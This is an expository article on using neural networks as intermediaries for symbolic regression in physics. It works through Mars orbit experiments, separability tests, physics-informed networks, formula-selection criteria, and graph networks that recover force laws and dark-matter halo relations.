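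A network can make it easier to differentiate noisy data. If two measurements have a typical error of σ and are a distance h apart, the slope between them has an error of √2·σ/h, so the error grows as the measurements get closer together. A network fitted to many measurements gives a smooth curve whose slope a program can compute at any point.

Li and colleagues used network-generated data to get the speed of Mars, which is not in Kepler's table. They shifted all 28 dates into a single orbital period of 687 days and trained a second network to predict the longitude from the time. They then picked 28 random times and compared the network's outputs 45 minutes before and after each one. A formula would have been hard to find here, because the known equation gives the time as a function of the longitude and cannot be solved for the longitude in closed form, which a network does not need.

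The speeds are less accurate than the positions, though. The network's typical error on the validation rows was 0.0039 radians, or 0.06 percent of a full turn. If that error were a wave repeating every 100 days, the speed would be off by about 0.00025 radians a day, which is nearly 3 percent of Mars's average speed. Differentiation can make a small relative error much larger, and taking the second derivative increases it further.

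### Finding structure in the data

Derivatives can also reveal that a problem with many inputs splits into smaller ones. AI Feynman, a program published by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark in 2020, popularized this idea. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and illustrates why splitting matters with the longest formula in the AI Feynman benchmark, a standard set of 120 physics equations. That formula has 40 nodes, and even if the shape of its expression tree were known, there would be about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the operators and variables.

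The tests for splitting are short. Suppose f depends on x and y. Write f_x and f_y for its slopes in the two directions, and f_xy for the rate at which the slope in x changes as y changes. If f is a sum of a function of x and a function of y, then f_xy = 0 everywhere. If f is a product of two such functions, then

f·f_xy − f_x·f_y = 0.

For example, if f = x²y, the slopes are f_x = 2xy and f_y = x², with f_xy = 2x. The terms f·f_xy and f_x·f_y both equal 2x³y, so they cancel.

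These tests need second derivatives at many points, which scattered measurements alone do not provide. A network can supply the derivatives, but they have to be accurate. If f_xy is 10 percent too high in the example, the difference is 0.2·x³y instead of zero, and the program cannot tell a true product from a function that only resembles one. Ibata and colleagues found that ordinary networks were usually too inaccurate for this, causing the tests to report false splits and miss real ones.

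NestyNet is a neural network whose derivatives have exact formulas. On the benchmark, its second derivatives were about 780 times more accurate than those of ordinary networks, or 250 times more accurate when the ordinary networks got an extra round of fine-tuning.

One example is the formula μ·√(Bₓ² + B_y² + B_z²), which has four inputs. The product test separates μ from the three field components. Another test shows that, as the three components vary, the function always changes fastest along the vector (Bₓ, B_y, B_z), which happens when a function depends only on that vector's length. The program replaces the three components with the sum of their squares, leaving two functions of one variable each, whose formulas are easy to find. With such steps and a new search method for the remaining pieces, NestyNet recovered all 120 equations exactly from noiseless data, which no program had done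 before.

This is consistent with the information argument, because the measurements already implied the structure and the network made it possible to compute. The network helps by making the search smaller, so the benefit should depend on whether the problem actually splits into parts and whether the network's form suits the problem.

Batley and colleagues' results fit this. Their network represents a function as a product of one-variable functions, or as a sum of several such products. They scored each problem for separability, where 1 means a perfect product, and compared PySR on the raw data with PySR on their network's outputs. These are four of their eight test functions, with the median error over five runs:

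| Function | Inputs | Separability | PySR alone | PySR on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bell curve in x₁ divided by 1.2 + (x₂ − 2.5)² | 2 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| A complicated wave in x | 1 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.000 |
| The same wave in x₁, times (x₂ − 5) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.000 |
| 10 / (5 + the sum of all (xᵢ − 3)²) | 5 | 0.63 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

The third row is the network route's clearest success. PySR alone ran for 175 seconds without finding the right form, while the network route found it in 54 seconds by fitting each factor separately. In the first two rows, PySR alone also found the right form, but with less accurate constants. The second function has a single input, so there was nothing to split, and the network route took 54 seconds, compared with 2 for PySR alone. The extra computing may explain some of the difference in accuracy, but smoothing cannot explain any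 of it because the data had no noise.

Using the network made the result worse in the last row. No finite sum of products equals that function, so the network could only approximate it, and its error carried over into the formula. Without the network, PySR found the exact form, though it took 568 seconds.

### Adding a known equation

A network can also contribute information that is missing from the measurements if somebody puts it there. A physics-informed network does this through its training. In addition to the usual error on the data, the training program penalizes the network wherever its output violates a differential equation that the researcher has supplied. For a function u(x, t) that should obey the heat equation, for instance, the penalty is the average square of

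∂u/∂t − α·∂²u/∂x².

The program can compute this at points where nobody measured anything, so the equation constrains the network between and beyond the data.

Tan and colleagues trained such networks on ten noise-free points each for three textbook systems: heat spreading along a rod, a vibrating string, and a damped oscillator such as a weight on a spring with friction. They generated 5,000 points from each network and ran PySR on them. These are the results, with the constants of the true solutions rounded:

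| System | True solution | Formula from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | e^(−1.974t) · sin(3.142x) | e^(−1.981t) · sin(3.144x) |
| String | cos(2.105t) · sin(3.142x) | cos(2.105t) · sin(3.147x) |
| Oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same ten points, predicted all three systems much less accurately than the physics-informed network. The difference was most striking for the oscillator, where the ten points covered only the first 36 percent of the time span, a little more than one full swing. Only the equation could guide predictions for the rest of the span, and the ordinary network was trained without it.

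Tan and colleagues describe the recovered solutions as exact. This is fair for heat and the string, apart from small errors in the constants, but too generous for the oscillator. The oscillator formula's frequency is 1.4 percent too low and it omits the shift of 0.100, though these two errors partly cancel. Its slope at time zero is also −2, whereas the true oscillator starts at rest.

The researchers left little to discover. They supplied the heat equation, the starting temperatures and the fixed temperatures at both ends of the rod, which together determine the solution except for the constant α. A single exact reading would be enough to find α. For example, if the temperature at the middle of the rod is 0.3727 at time 0.5, then α = −ln(0.3727)/(0.5·π²) = 0.2. For the oscillator, the researchers supplied even the constants. As with the three-row ellipse, ten points can determine much of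 the answer when its form is nearly settled.

The method is more interesting for equations that nobody can solve by hand, where a formula for the solution would be new. Tan and colleagues argue that a physics-informed network also has an advantage over direct symbolic regression, since the points it generates are consistent with the physics. This is reasonable and agrees with the information argument, because the equation supplies the additional information. But they don't report a direct symbolic regression on the ten points for comparison.

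### Checking the network before fitting formulas to it

Since the network's errors can pass into the formula, it makes sense to test the network before the search starts. Fernandez and Li did this for the diffusion decision model, a psychological model of quick choices between two options. In the model, evidence drifts toward one of two boundaries at a rate v, with random jitter, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. The other parameters are the distance between the boundaries (set by a), the starting point z, and the time t taken by everything except deciding, such as pressing the button.

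To estimate these four parameters from someone's responses, psychologists need the likelihood, which gives the probability of each response time and choice for given parameter values. Many such models have no usable formula for it, so researchers train a network on simulated responses instead. Fernandez and Li wanted to turn the network into a short, readable formula that would run much faster. They chose a model whose exact likelihood is known so they could check every step.

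The network first had to pass several tests of how well its predicted probabilities matched simulated responses. In the test that mattered most for its purpose, Fernandez and Li simulated 1,000 responses from each of 60 people with known parameters, then estimated those parameters once with the exact likelihood and once with the network. Both sets of estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98 or higher for all four parameters.

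The check found no fault in the network, but it did show where later faults came from. If a formula estimated the parameters badly, the information must have been lost in the step from network to formula.

Such losses were common. When the search minimized only the squared error against the network, just 12 of 968 formulas (1.2 percent) recovered all four parameters. One of the failures initially appeared successful, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.98. But a second check, on the formulas themselves, showed that its estimates clustered at the edges of the permitted range, for a in 53 percent of the simulated people and for z in 85 percent. The correlations stayed high because estimates tended to be at the upper edge for people with high true values and at the lower edge for people with low ones.

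Fernandez and Li then changed what the search was looking for. Their new objective, leaving aside two technical constraints, is

squared error against the network + λ·(1 − R),

where R is a quick estimate of how well a formula recovers the parameters. It goes up when the estimates correlate with the true values and down when they sit at the edge of the range. With λ = 1, the share of formulas that recovered everything rose to 19.5 percent. With λ = 10 it fell back to 2.1 percent, probably because the search then had too little guidance from the network.

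The highlighted formula has 25 nodes, and its squared error against the network is about twice the median for all the formulas found, so a search for the closest match would not have selected it. On 90 simulated people not used in any earlier step, its estimates still correlated with the true values at 0.90 or higher for every parameter.

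## Choosing one formula from many

All the formulas on a Pareto front are in a sense "the best", as *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out, so researchers need a second rule that sets how much an extra unit of length must improve accuracy. The two-stage approach assumes that this rule picks out the true law. It did in Li and colleagues' first Mars experiment, where the error fell by a factor of 22 when the search reached the ellipse, but in their second, on the speed of Mars, they chose a wrong formula.

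### A formula for the speed of Mars

The second experiment started from the speeds that Li and colleagues had computed with their second network, one angular speed ω for each of 28 random times. They searched for a formula for ω² in terms of the distance r. The search had r, r² and r³ as ready-made inputs, but not r⁴. These are the results, with r in AU and ω in radians per day:

| Size | Error | Formula for ω² |
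|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000022 | 0.0000818954 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.000298491 / r³ |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.000218591·(1.92033 − r) |
| 6 | 0.000003 | 0.000390417 / r³ − 0.0000265592 |
| 13 | 0.000003 | 0.000395123 / (r² − 0.000290053/(r − 1.48997)) − 0.0000850685 |
| 16 | 0.000002 | a fraction containing cos(−2147483648·r³) |
| 22 | 0.000001 | a longer fraction containing cos(−r³/0.0000379879) |

Li and colleagues chose the formula of size 4 and rewrote it as r³ω² = 0.000298. A body moving in a circle accelerates toward the center at rω², so they read the formula as an acceleration of 0.000298/r². Multiplying this acceleration by the planet's mass gives a force that falls with the square of the distance, which is Newton's law of gravitation.

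They sensibly warned readers not to mistake the formula for Kepler's third law, since that law relates the average distances and orbital periods of different planets, and the data came from Mars alone. But they also said the formula means that r³ω² stays constant for Mars throughout its orbit, which is not true.

### Checking the formula by hand

The Sun pulls Mars straight toward itself, so the pull cannot change Mars's angular momentum. For a planet of fixed mass, this means that r²ω is constant. Call the constant h. It is twice the area that the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out per day, so this is Kepler's second law, the rule that the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It follows that

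ω² = h²/r⁴ and r³ω² = h²/r.

The quantity that Li and colleagues took to be constant is therefore larger when Mars is near the Sun.

One can check this on Kepler's table without a network. Seven pairs of rows are less than eleven days apart, and dividing the change in longitude by the time between them gives an average speed:

| Dates | Average r (AU) | ω (radians per day) | r³ω² | r²ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
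| August 1593 | 1.3857 | 0.01101 | 0.000323 | 0.02115 |
| June 1591 | 1.4475 | 0.01009 | 0.000309 | 0.02114 |
| October–November 1595 | 1.4833 | 0.00961 | 0.000302 | 0.02115 |
| April 1589 | 1.5702 | 0.00856 | 0.000283 | 0.02110 |
| December 1582 | 1.6227 | 0.00797 | 0.000272 | 0.02099 |
| March 1587 | 1.6456 | 0.00781 | 0.000272 | 0.02116 |
| January–February 1585 | 1.6631 | 0.00765 | 0.000269 | 0.02114 |

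Between the first row and the last, r³ω² falls steadily by a sixth, while r²ω varies by less than 1 percent. Kepler computed these longitudes and distances from his own models, so the table is not independent evidence about Mars. But Li and colleagues started from the same rows, which did contain the correct relation.

Modern values give the same answer. Mars has an average distance of a = 1.52366 AU, an eccentricity of ε = 0.09341 and a period of T = 686.97 days. Then h = 2πa²·√(1 − ε²)/T = 0.02114, and the distance runs from a(1 − ε) to a(1 + ε):

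| | Perihelion | Aphelion |
|---|---|---|
| Distance r (AU) | 1.3813 | 1.6660 |
| r³ω² | 0.000324 | 0.000268 |
| True ω² | 0.0001228 | 0.0000580 |
| ω² from the size-4 formula | 0.0001132 (8 percent too low) | 0.0000646 (11 percent too high) |
| ω² from the size-6 formula | 0.0001216 (1 percent too low) | 0.0000579 (0.2 percent too low) |

The value of r³ω² is 21 percent higher at perihelion than at aphelion. The chosen formula's error in the list of results was already a sign of this. That error is 0.000006, about 7 percent of a typical ω² value of 0.000082. Using the wrong power of r would by itself produce an error of about 0.0000056 over a full orbit, which is nearly all of the formula's error.

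The size-6 formula also contains r³ but subtracts a constant, which halves the error. It isn't the true law either, but it stays within about 1 percent of h²/r⁴ over the distances that Mars covers. Most of its remaining error must therefore come from the speeds, which Li and colleagues got by differentiating a network. The true law would have had an error of about 0.000003 on the same data.

### How the wrong formula won

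The inputs included r³ but not r⁴, which favored formulas that use r³. A constant divided by r³ has size 4. To divide by r⁴, the search had to multiply r by r³ first, which brings the size to 6. At that size, the true law, with its single constant, competed with the formula that subtracts a constant from a multiple of 1/r³, and the extra constant gives that formula more freedom to fit the network's mistakes. The list has only one formula per size, so it doesn't show whether the search narrowly rejected the true law or never tried it. If r⁴ had been an input, the true law would have had size 4 and about half the error of the formula that Li and colleagues chose.

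A score that rewards the sharpest drop in error also favored r³. Going from size 1 to size 4 lowers the natural logarithm of the error by 0.43 per unit of size. The next two steps, to sizes 5 and 6, lower it by 0.41 and 0.29. The size-4 formula wins by so little that rounding could decide the result, because the errors have only one digit. Most of its gain also comes from replacing a constant with something that decreases with distance, which many formulas do. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) predicts the same problem in its own work, where ranking by the score alone would favor simple equations that capture only the main influences.

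A stricter cut-off would not have helped. PySR's default rule, which *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) calls a practical trade-off between interpretability and fidelity, sets the cut-off at 1.5 times the lowest loss. Judging by the printed errors, it would have discarded every formula except the one of size 22. The cosine in that formula goes through more than 8,000 cycles between perihelion and aphelion, so its values at the 28 data points are effectively random. With so few points, the search can pick a set of values that happens to match the errors.

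The chosen formula also seemed right, because r³ω² is constant in a circular orbit and equals GM, the Sun's mass times the gravitational constant. It also has the same value for every planet when computed from the planet's average distance and average angular speed, which is Kepler's third law. Li and colleagues noticed that their constant, divided by 4π², is within 1 percent of the modern value for that law, and suggested that the formula might lead to the law.

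The agreement has a simpler explanation. On an elliptical orbit, r³ω² = GM·l/r, where l is the planet's distance from the Sun at 90 degrees from perihelion, or 1.510 AU for Mars. So r³ω² is above GM when Mars is closer than l and below GM when it is farther away. A constant fitted to the whole orbit falls between these extremes, close to GM.

The step to Newton's law also contains a mistake, which happens to cancel the first. The acceleration toward the center is rω² only in a circular orbit. On an ellipse the distance r also changes, so the acceleration toward the Sun is rω² − r̈, where r̈ is the second derivative of r with respect to time. If Li and colleagues had taken the same step from the correct relation, they would have got rω² = h²/r³, an inverse-cube law.

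The correct derivation needs both the ellipse and the second law. Differentiating r = l/(1 + ε·cos ν) twice and using r²ω = h gives

r̈ = h²/r³ − h²/(l·r²).

Subtracting this from rω² = h²/r³ leaves h²/(l·r²), which is the inverse-square law. The formula from the first Mars experiment gives the ellipse, so the second experiment only had to find that r²ω is constant.

### Simulating the whole path

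A formula for speed also predicts positions, and these can be a better test than the speeds themselves. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) chose their formulas this way in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. They look for inputs that make a machine violate its safety requirements. Their test case is a magnet that floats above a coil and must, among other requirements, settle near its target position within a set time. To avoid running many experiments, they train a neural ODE, a network that predicts how fast the machine's state is changing. A solver adds up these rates to get the machine's path. They then fit formulas to the rates.

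The formula of complexity 30 matched the rates best. But when Kötz and colleagues used each formula to simulate whole paths, a formula of complexity 23 came closer to the recorded ones. They therefore choose the formula with the lowest error over the whole path, and reject formulas that do not depend on the machine's input or that become unstable in simulation.

The two tests can disagree because errors in a rate add up over time. If the speed a formula predicts is always slightly too high, the predicted position drifts further off. If the speed alternates quickly between too high and too low, the errors mostly cancel and the position stays about right. The average size of the rate errors can be the same in both cases.

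However, Kötz and colleagues had trained the network on these same recorded paths, so simulating them tested the formulas on a different quantity but not on new data. They tested the chosen formula on new data afterward, by using it to compute an input that should make the magnet violate a requirement and then trying that input on the system itself. They measure the outcome by robustness, a number that is negative if the system violates the requirement. In the example they plot, the predicted robustness was −2.13 and the actual robustness was −2.01. When such a prediction fails, they add the new path to the training data and start again.

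The same kind of simulation exposes the Mars formula. The time that Mars takes to get from perihelion to a given angle is the integral of 1/ω over the angles in between, and one can compute it with the true speed and with the formula's:

| Angle from perihelion | True time (days) | Time by the size-4 formula (days) | Position by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 151.3 | 155.0 | 2° behind |
| 180° | 343.5 | 340.3 | 1° ahead |
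| 270° | 535.6 | 525.6 | 5° ahead |
| 360° | 687.0 | 680.6 | 4° ahead |

Kepler's calculated directions were within a tenth of a degree of Tycho's observations, so an error of 5 degrees would have been obvious to both. Changing the constant to get the right period would still leave Mars nearly 3 degrees behind at the first 90-degree mark. The size-6 formula stays within 1 degree for the whole orbit.

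Li and colleagues could have run this test by comparing the formulas' positions with rows of Kepler's table that they had kept out of the training. Neither the network nor the search had used those rows.

### Other selection rules

Statisticians have other ways to trade length against error. One is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a formula with p fitted constants and n measurements,

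BIC = −2·ln L + p·ln n,

where L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the measurements are if the formula is true and the noise has an assumed form. The lowest BIC wins. With 100 measurements, each additional constant has to lower the first term by at least 4.6 to be worth including.

Another criterion is minimum description length (MDL), which picks the formula with the shortest description. The length is the information needed to write down the formula and record how the data depart from it. Both operators and constants add to the length, so MDL also penalizes a complicated structure.

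Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested such rules on seven known formulas. They generated 100 noisy points from each and hid the true formula among altered versions that overfitted the noise. They then ranked the candidates by each rule and noted the position of the true formula:

| Rule | Average position of the true formula | Best position in the seven tests |
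|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error | 61.7 | 21 |
| Akaike information criterion (like BIC, but each constant costs 2) | 8.9 | 4 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 |
| MDL | 5.1 | 2 |

Penalizing length helps a lot, and BIC and MDL are clearly better than choosing by accuracy. But no rule ranked the true formula first in any of the seven tests.

The conditions were also favorable, since the noise was random and the researchers knew its size. Soltani and colleagues describe another 2026 comparison, which used 20 real datasets and included PySR's score. No rule was reliable across all the datasets. Rules that stressed accuracy tended to overfit, and rules that stressed simplicity tended to choose formulas that were too crude.

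BIC and similar rules are even less reliable in the two-stage approach, because they usually assume independent errors, which network-generated points do not provide. In the first Mars experiment, with 1,000 generated points, each constant would add a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9. The longest formula on the list has three more constants than the ellipse, which would add about 21 to its BIC. But it also cuts the error from 0.000136 to 0.00003 AU, which lowers the first term of the BIC by about 3,000 if one treats the errors as independent noise of unknown size. BIC would therefore have selected the longest formula, a set of nested fractions, over the ellipse. Li and colleagues did better by looking for a sharp drop in error.

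### Units, repeated runs and the full list

Researchers can also filter formulas using what they know about the subject. *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin, 2025) looks for formulas that give the energy of a crystal sheet from the distance between two defects, such as missing atoms. The filters it lists include symmetry checks and unit checks, which reject formulas that, for instance, add a distance to a time. It also requires formulas to behave reasonably at large distances.

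This check would not have caught the mistake about Mars. A fitted constant can have any units, so both r³ω² and r⁴ω² pass. A stricter check that allowed only GM as a constant might even have supported the wrong formula, because r³ω² is the only combination with the right units. The true relation involves h, which depends on the particular orbit. Unit checks are therefore most useful when researchers already know which constants belong in the law.

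Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin write that the formulas are "not unique" and reflect the user's choices, intuition and experience. They sometimes deliberately chose a simpler formula over the most accurate one. One of their formulas multiplies a wave by a decaying exponential, which they think resembles known effects of electrons in crystals. They call the result a hypothesis, which seems right, since the Mars formula also resembled known physics.

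Running the search many times shows whether a formula was a lucky find. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a comparison with 30 runs per program, on problems that already have an accepted formula. Some of the formulas the programs returned were simpler but less precise than the accepted one, and others were longer but more accurate. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of how protons stream out of colliding atomic nuclei, selected its equations from 25 runs of PySR. The researchers also required the equations to be well behaved over the whole range of the data, which should exclude formulas like the ones with the wild cosines.

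When several equations in the proton study were about equally accurate and equally long but had noticeably different shapes, the researchers chose the one that looked most like the output of a neural network, because the networks were generally more accurate and varied less from run to run. This is a modest use of a network, since it only breaks ties, but networks that give similar results can still share the same error.

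Repeated runs have a similar weakness. If Li and colleagues had run their search 25 times, they might well have got the r³ formula every time, because r⁴ would still have been missing from the inputs. Runs that also vary the inputs, the allowed operations and the network are more informative.

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole list of formulas with their errors. The star formation researchers kept four equations from each experiment instead of one, and each had to have a lower error than the best existing physics-based formula. This requirement guards against choosing an equation just because it is short. Tan and colleagues print all eleven formulas from one of their searches, for a force that a network had learned. Readers can calculate from the printed losses that the winner scored 0.354, only slightly above the 0.340 of the formula two nodes shorter.

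To their credit, Li and colleagues also published their full list of formulas. Without it, a reader would have seen only r³ω² = 0.000298, which resembles Kepler's third law, and could not have known that subtracting a constant halves the error.

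## Building the network so that its parts can be read

In both Mars experiments, the formula search used only the network's inputs and outputs, and no part of the network was meant to represent a force or a mass. The alternative is to build the network from parts that should correspond to quantities in a theory, then fit a formula to each part. Cranmer and colleagues developed this approach in 2020 with graph networks, which suit systems of many interacting objects.

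### A graph network, step by step

A graph is a set of nodes with connections between them, called edges. To model particles that pull on each other, researchers make each particle a node that carries its position, velocity, mass and charge, and put an edge between every two particles. The network then predicts the acceleration of particle i in three steps:

1. For every other particle j, an edge function takes the data of both particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
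2. The program adds up all the messages to particle i, component by component.
3. A node function takes this sum and the data of particle i, and outputs the acceleration.

With vᵢ for the data of particle i, this is

aᵢ = node(vᵢ, Σⱼ edge(vᵢ, vⱼ)).

Both functions are ordinary neural networks, and the same edge function is applied to every pair. The design mirrors Newtonian mechanics, in which a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. The edge function could therefore learn to compute the force, and the node function could learn to divide the total by the mass. But training only compares the predicted accelerations with the true ones, so it doesn't require the two functions to split the calculation this way.

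Dividing the network into parts still makes the formula search much smaller. The raw data contain only accelerations, but the trained network also supplies the messages, so one can fit each of the two functions separately. With K candidate formulas for each function, there are 2K formulas to try instead of K² combinations.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a direct search, giving Eureqa, an older symbolic regression program, the data of all six particles in a simulation with a 1/r² force. Eureqa's formula for the acceleration of particle 2 contained the coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not those of particle 2, so it could not have been right.

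However, the network in this comparison had a built-in structure that the direct search had to find. A formula search could also start from the assumption that the acceleration is a sum of one unknown function over the other particles, and it would then have to find only that function. The network might still be faster, because a program can adjust the network's weights gradually, whereas a formula search has to try candidates one by one.

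### Recovering forces from simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles in two and three dimensions. The forces included attraction that falls off as 1/r or 1/r², forces between electric charges, spring forces, and a force that vanishes below a distance of 2. After training a network on each system, they recorded 5,000 messages and searched for a formula for the message component that varied most. They supplied the separations Δx and Δy and the distance r as inputs to the search.

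A force in a plane has two components, but the messages in the standard network had 100. The researchers compared this network with three others that limited the messages:

| Network | Prediction error | Match between messages and forces (R²) | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 100 components, no limit | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Bottleneck: as many components as the force has | 1.6 | 0.993 | 8 |
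| L1: 100 components, with a penalty on their size | 1.2 | 0.990 | 6 |
| KL: 100 noisy components, with a penalty on the information they carry | 9.3 | 0.770 | 4 |

The middle columns are for the 1/r² force in two dimensions. R² measures how well a weighted sum of the true force components reproduces the messages, and a value of 1 is a perfect match. The last column covers four kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions.

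The standard network predicted as well as the bottleneck network, although its main message components had almost no linear relation to the forces. So accurate predictions are not evidence that a part of the network has its intended meaning. Tan and colleagues explain that a network without suitable constraints can spread one function over several components, leaving no single component worth fitting a formula to. They also point to transformers trained on orbits, which predicted well without containing Newton's law.

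### Why messages match forces only up to a linear transformation

Even in a well-constrained network, the messages don't have to equal the forces. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* sketched the reason in 2019, and Cranmer and colleagues developed the argument. Ignore mass for the moment, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. If a particle receives only the message e₁, the node function must output the force f₁, and if it receives only e₂, the output must be f₂. If it receives both, the output must be f₁ + f₂. Therefore

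node(e₁ + e₂) = node(e₁) + node(e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, so it multiplies the message by a fixed matrix. If the message has as many components as the force and the matrix is invertible, each message is the force multiplied by the inverse matrix, which may rotate, stretch or mirror it. If the message has 100 components and the force has two, the matrix has no inverse, and the messages can contain a lot of information that the node function discards.

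For springs in two dimensions, for example, the search returned a formula that simplifies to

message ≈ (1 − 1/r)·(0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy).

The true force is proportional to (1 − 1/r)·(Δx, Δy). The search therefore found how the force depends on distance, including that it vanishes at r = 1. But the numbers 0.60 and 1.36 only describe the network's coordinates. The node function can reverse the message's sign and change its scale, so one has to examine both to learn how strong the spring is, or even whether a stretched spring pulls or pushes.

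The argument also assumes that the network works for any number of particles. If it trains only on systems of four, each particle always receives three messages. The edge function can then add a constant to every message, as long as the node function subtracts three times that constant from their sum. The constants would cancel in training, but the network would give wrong accelerations for five particles.

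### Pruning the messages

The bottleneck network recovered every force law in the table, but its designers had to know how many components the force had. Tan and colleagues (2026) tried pruning instead. Their network starts with a wide message. During training, the program repeatedly sets to zero the components that vary least over a sample of 10,240 data points. Pruning ends 65 percent of the way through training, which leaves the remaining components time to adjust.

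They tested this on four particles in a plane with four kinds of force, and fitted a formula to each of two message components, giving eight formulas per network. The pruned and bottleneck networks gave the right form all eight times, the L1 network six times, and the KL and standard networks four times each. The standard network did better than in 2020, though both of its spring formulas contained only Δy. The counting was fairly generous, since one of the pruned network's eight successes had an extra constant next to r and another lacked Δy.

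Tan and colleagues write that pruning requires no prior knowledge of the system's dimension, but the documentation for their software, SymTorch, suggests that the user may still choose how many components remain. In its *Pruning Demo*, which uses a simpler problem, the user sets this number to two before training. Its *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs* describes a pruned force network that also ends with two components. If the user set that number too, the program chose only which components to keep. One could find the right number by pruning to several sizes and seeing when the predictions get worse.

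The formulas also show a drawback of the linear transformation. In the 1/r² simulation, the force between two particles is proportional to m₁·m₂, but the recovered messages contain only m₂, the mass of the pulling particle. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can learn accelerations instead of forces, because the node function can either divide the sum of the messages by m₁ or leave it unchanged. In the simulation with charges, the printed formula contains q₁·q₂ and no mass, so the message is a force. Anyone who mistook the first formula for a force would conclude that a heavy particle and a light one pull on each other with unequal strength, contrary to Newton's third law.

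### The solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by building more physics into the network. They modeled the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their data gave each body's position and velocity, but not its mass, every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and validated it on the last three.

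| Assumption | How it enters the network |
|---|---|
| The law is the same everywhere | The inputs contain only differences in position |
| The law is the same in every direction | The training program rotates the whole system at random |
| Forces on a body add up | The network sums the messages |
| Newton's third law | The network computes one force per pair and reverses its sign for the other body |
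| Newton's second law | The network divides the total force by one adjustable number per body |

The adjustable numbers serve as masses, and training sets them along with the weights. Newton's third law makes this possible. If two bodies pull on each other equally hard, the ratio of the accelerations they cause in each other gives the ratio of their masses. These ratios leave the overall scale undetermined, so the researchers set the Sun's number to 1.

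The network's mean squared relative error in acceleration was about 0.2 percent on the validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 to 5 percent. The orbits it predicted drifted away from the true ones after several months. The researchers then ran PySR on 500 forces from the network, and out of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the highest score was

F = −G·M₁·M₂·**r**/r³,

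where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies. This is Newton's law of gravitation. The formula also predicted the three validation years better than the other candidates that the researchers compared, which is the kind of test that would have exposed the wrong formula for the speed of Mars.

The masses from the first stage were off by 9.1 percent on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the error to 1.6 percent. With these masses, the formula predicted the orbits as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. Refitting helped because the network's errors no longer distorted the masses. The largest remaining errors were for bodies that hardly affect others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its motion doesn't reveal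 its mass.

This is a much stronger result than the Mars experiments, but it has a similar weakness. The data, which Lemos and colleagues describe as observations, come from HORIZONS, NASA's online ephemeris, which is a table of computed positions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory fits a gravitational model to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements and uses it to calculate the positions, here for 31 bodies every half hour over 33 years. The positions are extremely accurate, but as with Kepler's table, the law that the experiment recovered had already been used to produce them.

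### Dark matter and other problems

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem for which nobody knew the formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to use nearby halos to predict the density of matter around a given halo. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. They expressed the density as δ, which is 0 where the density is average and 1 where it is twice the average.

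They used an L1 network with 100 message components, and only one of them ended up varying noticeably. This is better evidence than the pruning experiment that a network can find the size of the message by itself. The formulas for the edge and node functions combined into

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃·Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆·rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Here Mᵢ is the mass of the halo, rᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, and the seven constants come from a final fit to the data. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers had designed by hand.

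Both formulas effectively add up the mass of all halos within a certain radius. The hand-made formula sets this radius at 20 distance units, about 60 million light years, while the new formula has a radius fitted to the data. Cranmer and colleagues say that the sum in the new formula scales inversely with distance, but the fitted value of C₇ is 20.3, which makes the decline extremely steep. Compared with a halo right next to the center, a halo at a certain distance counts 50 percent, one 10 percent closer than that counts 89 percent, and one 10 percent farther away counts only 13 percent. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the radius, which one could check by fitting it in the hand-made formula too.

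The researchers next left out the halos with δ above 1, a fifth of the data, and repeated the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form, with these average errors:

| | Halos like those in training | Left-out halos in dense regions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate on the kind of halo it was trained on, but its error more than doubled in the dense regions, while the formula's error rose by only a tenth. This supports the formula as a predictor beyond the training data, though the evidence comes from one split of one simulation. The formula doesn't yet explain the density. Cranmer and colleagues found it reasonable that nearby mass matters most, but they called the other differences from the hand-made formula "less clear" and left them for later work.

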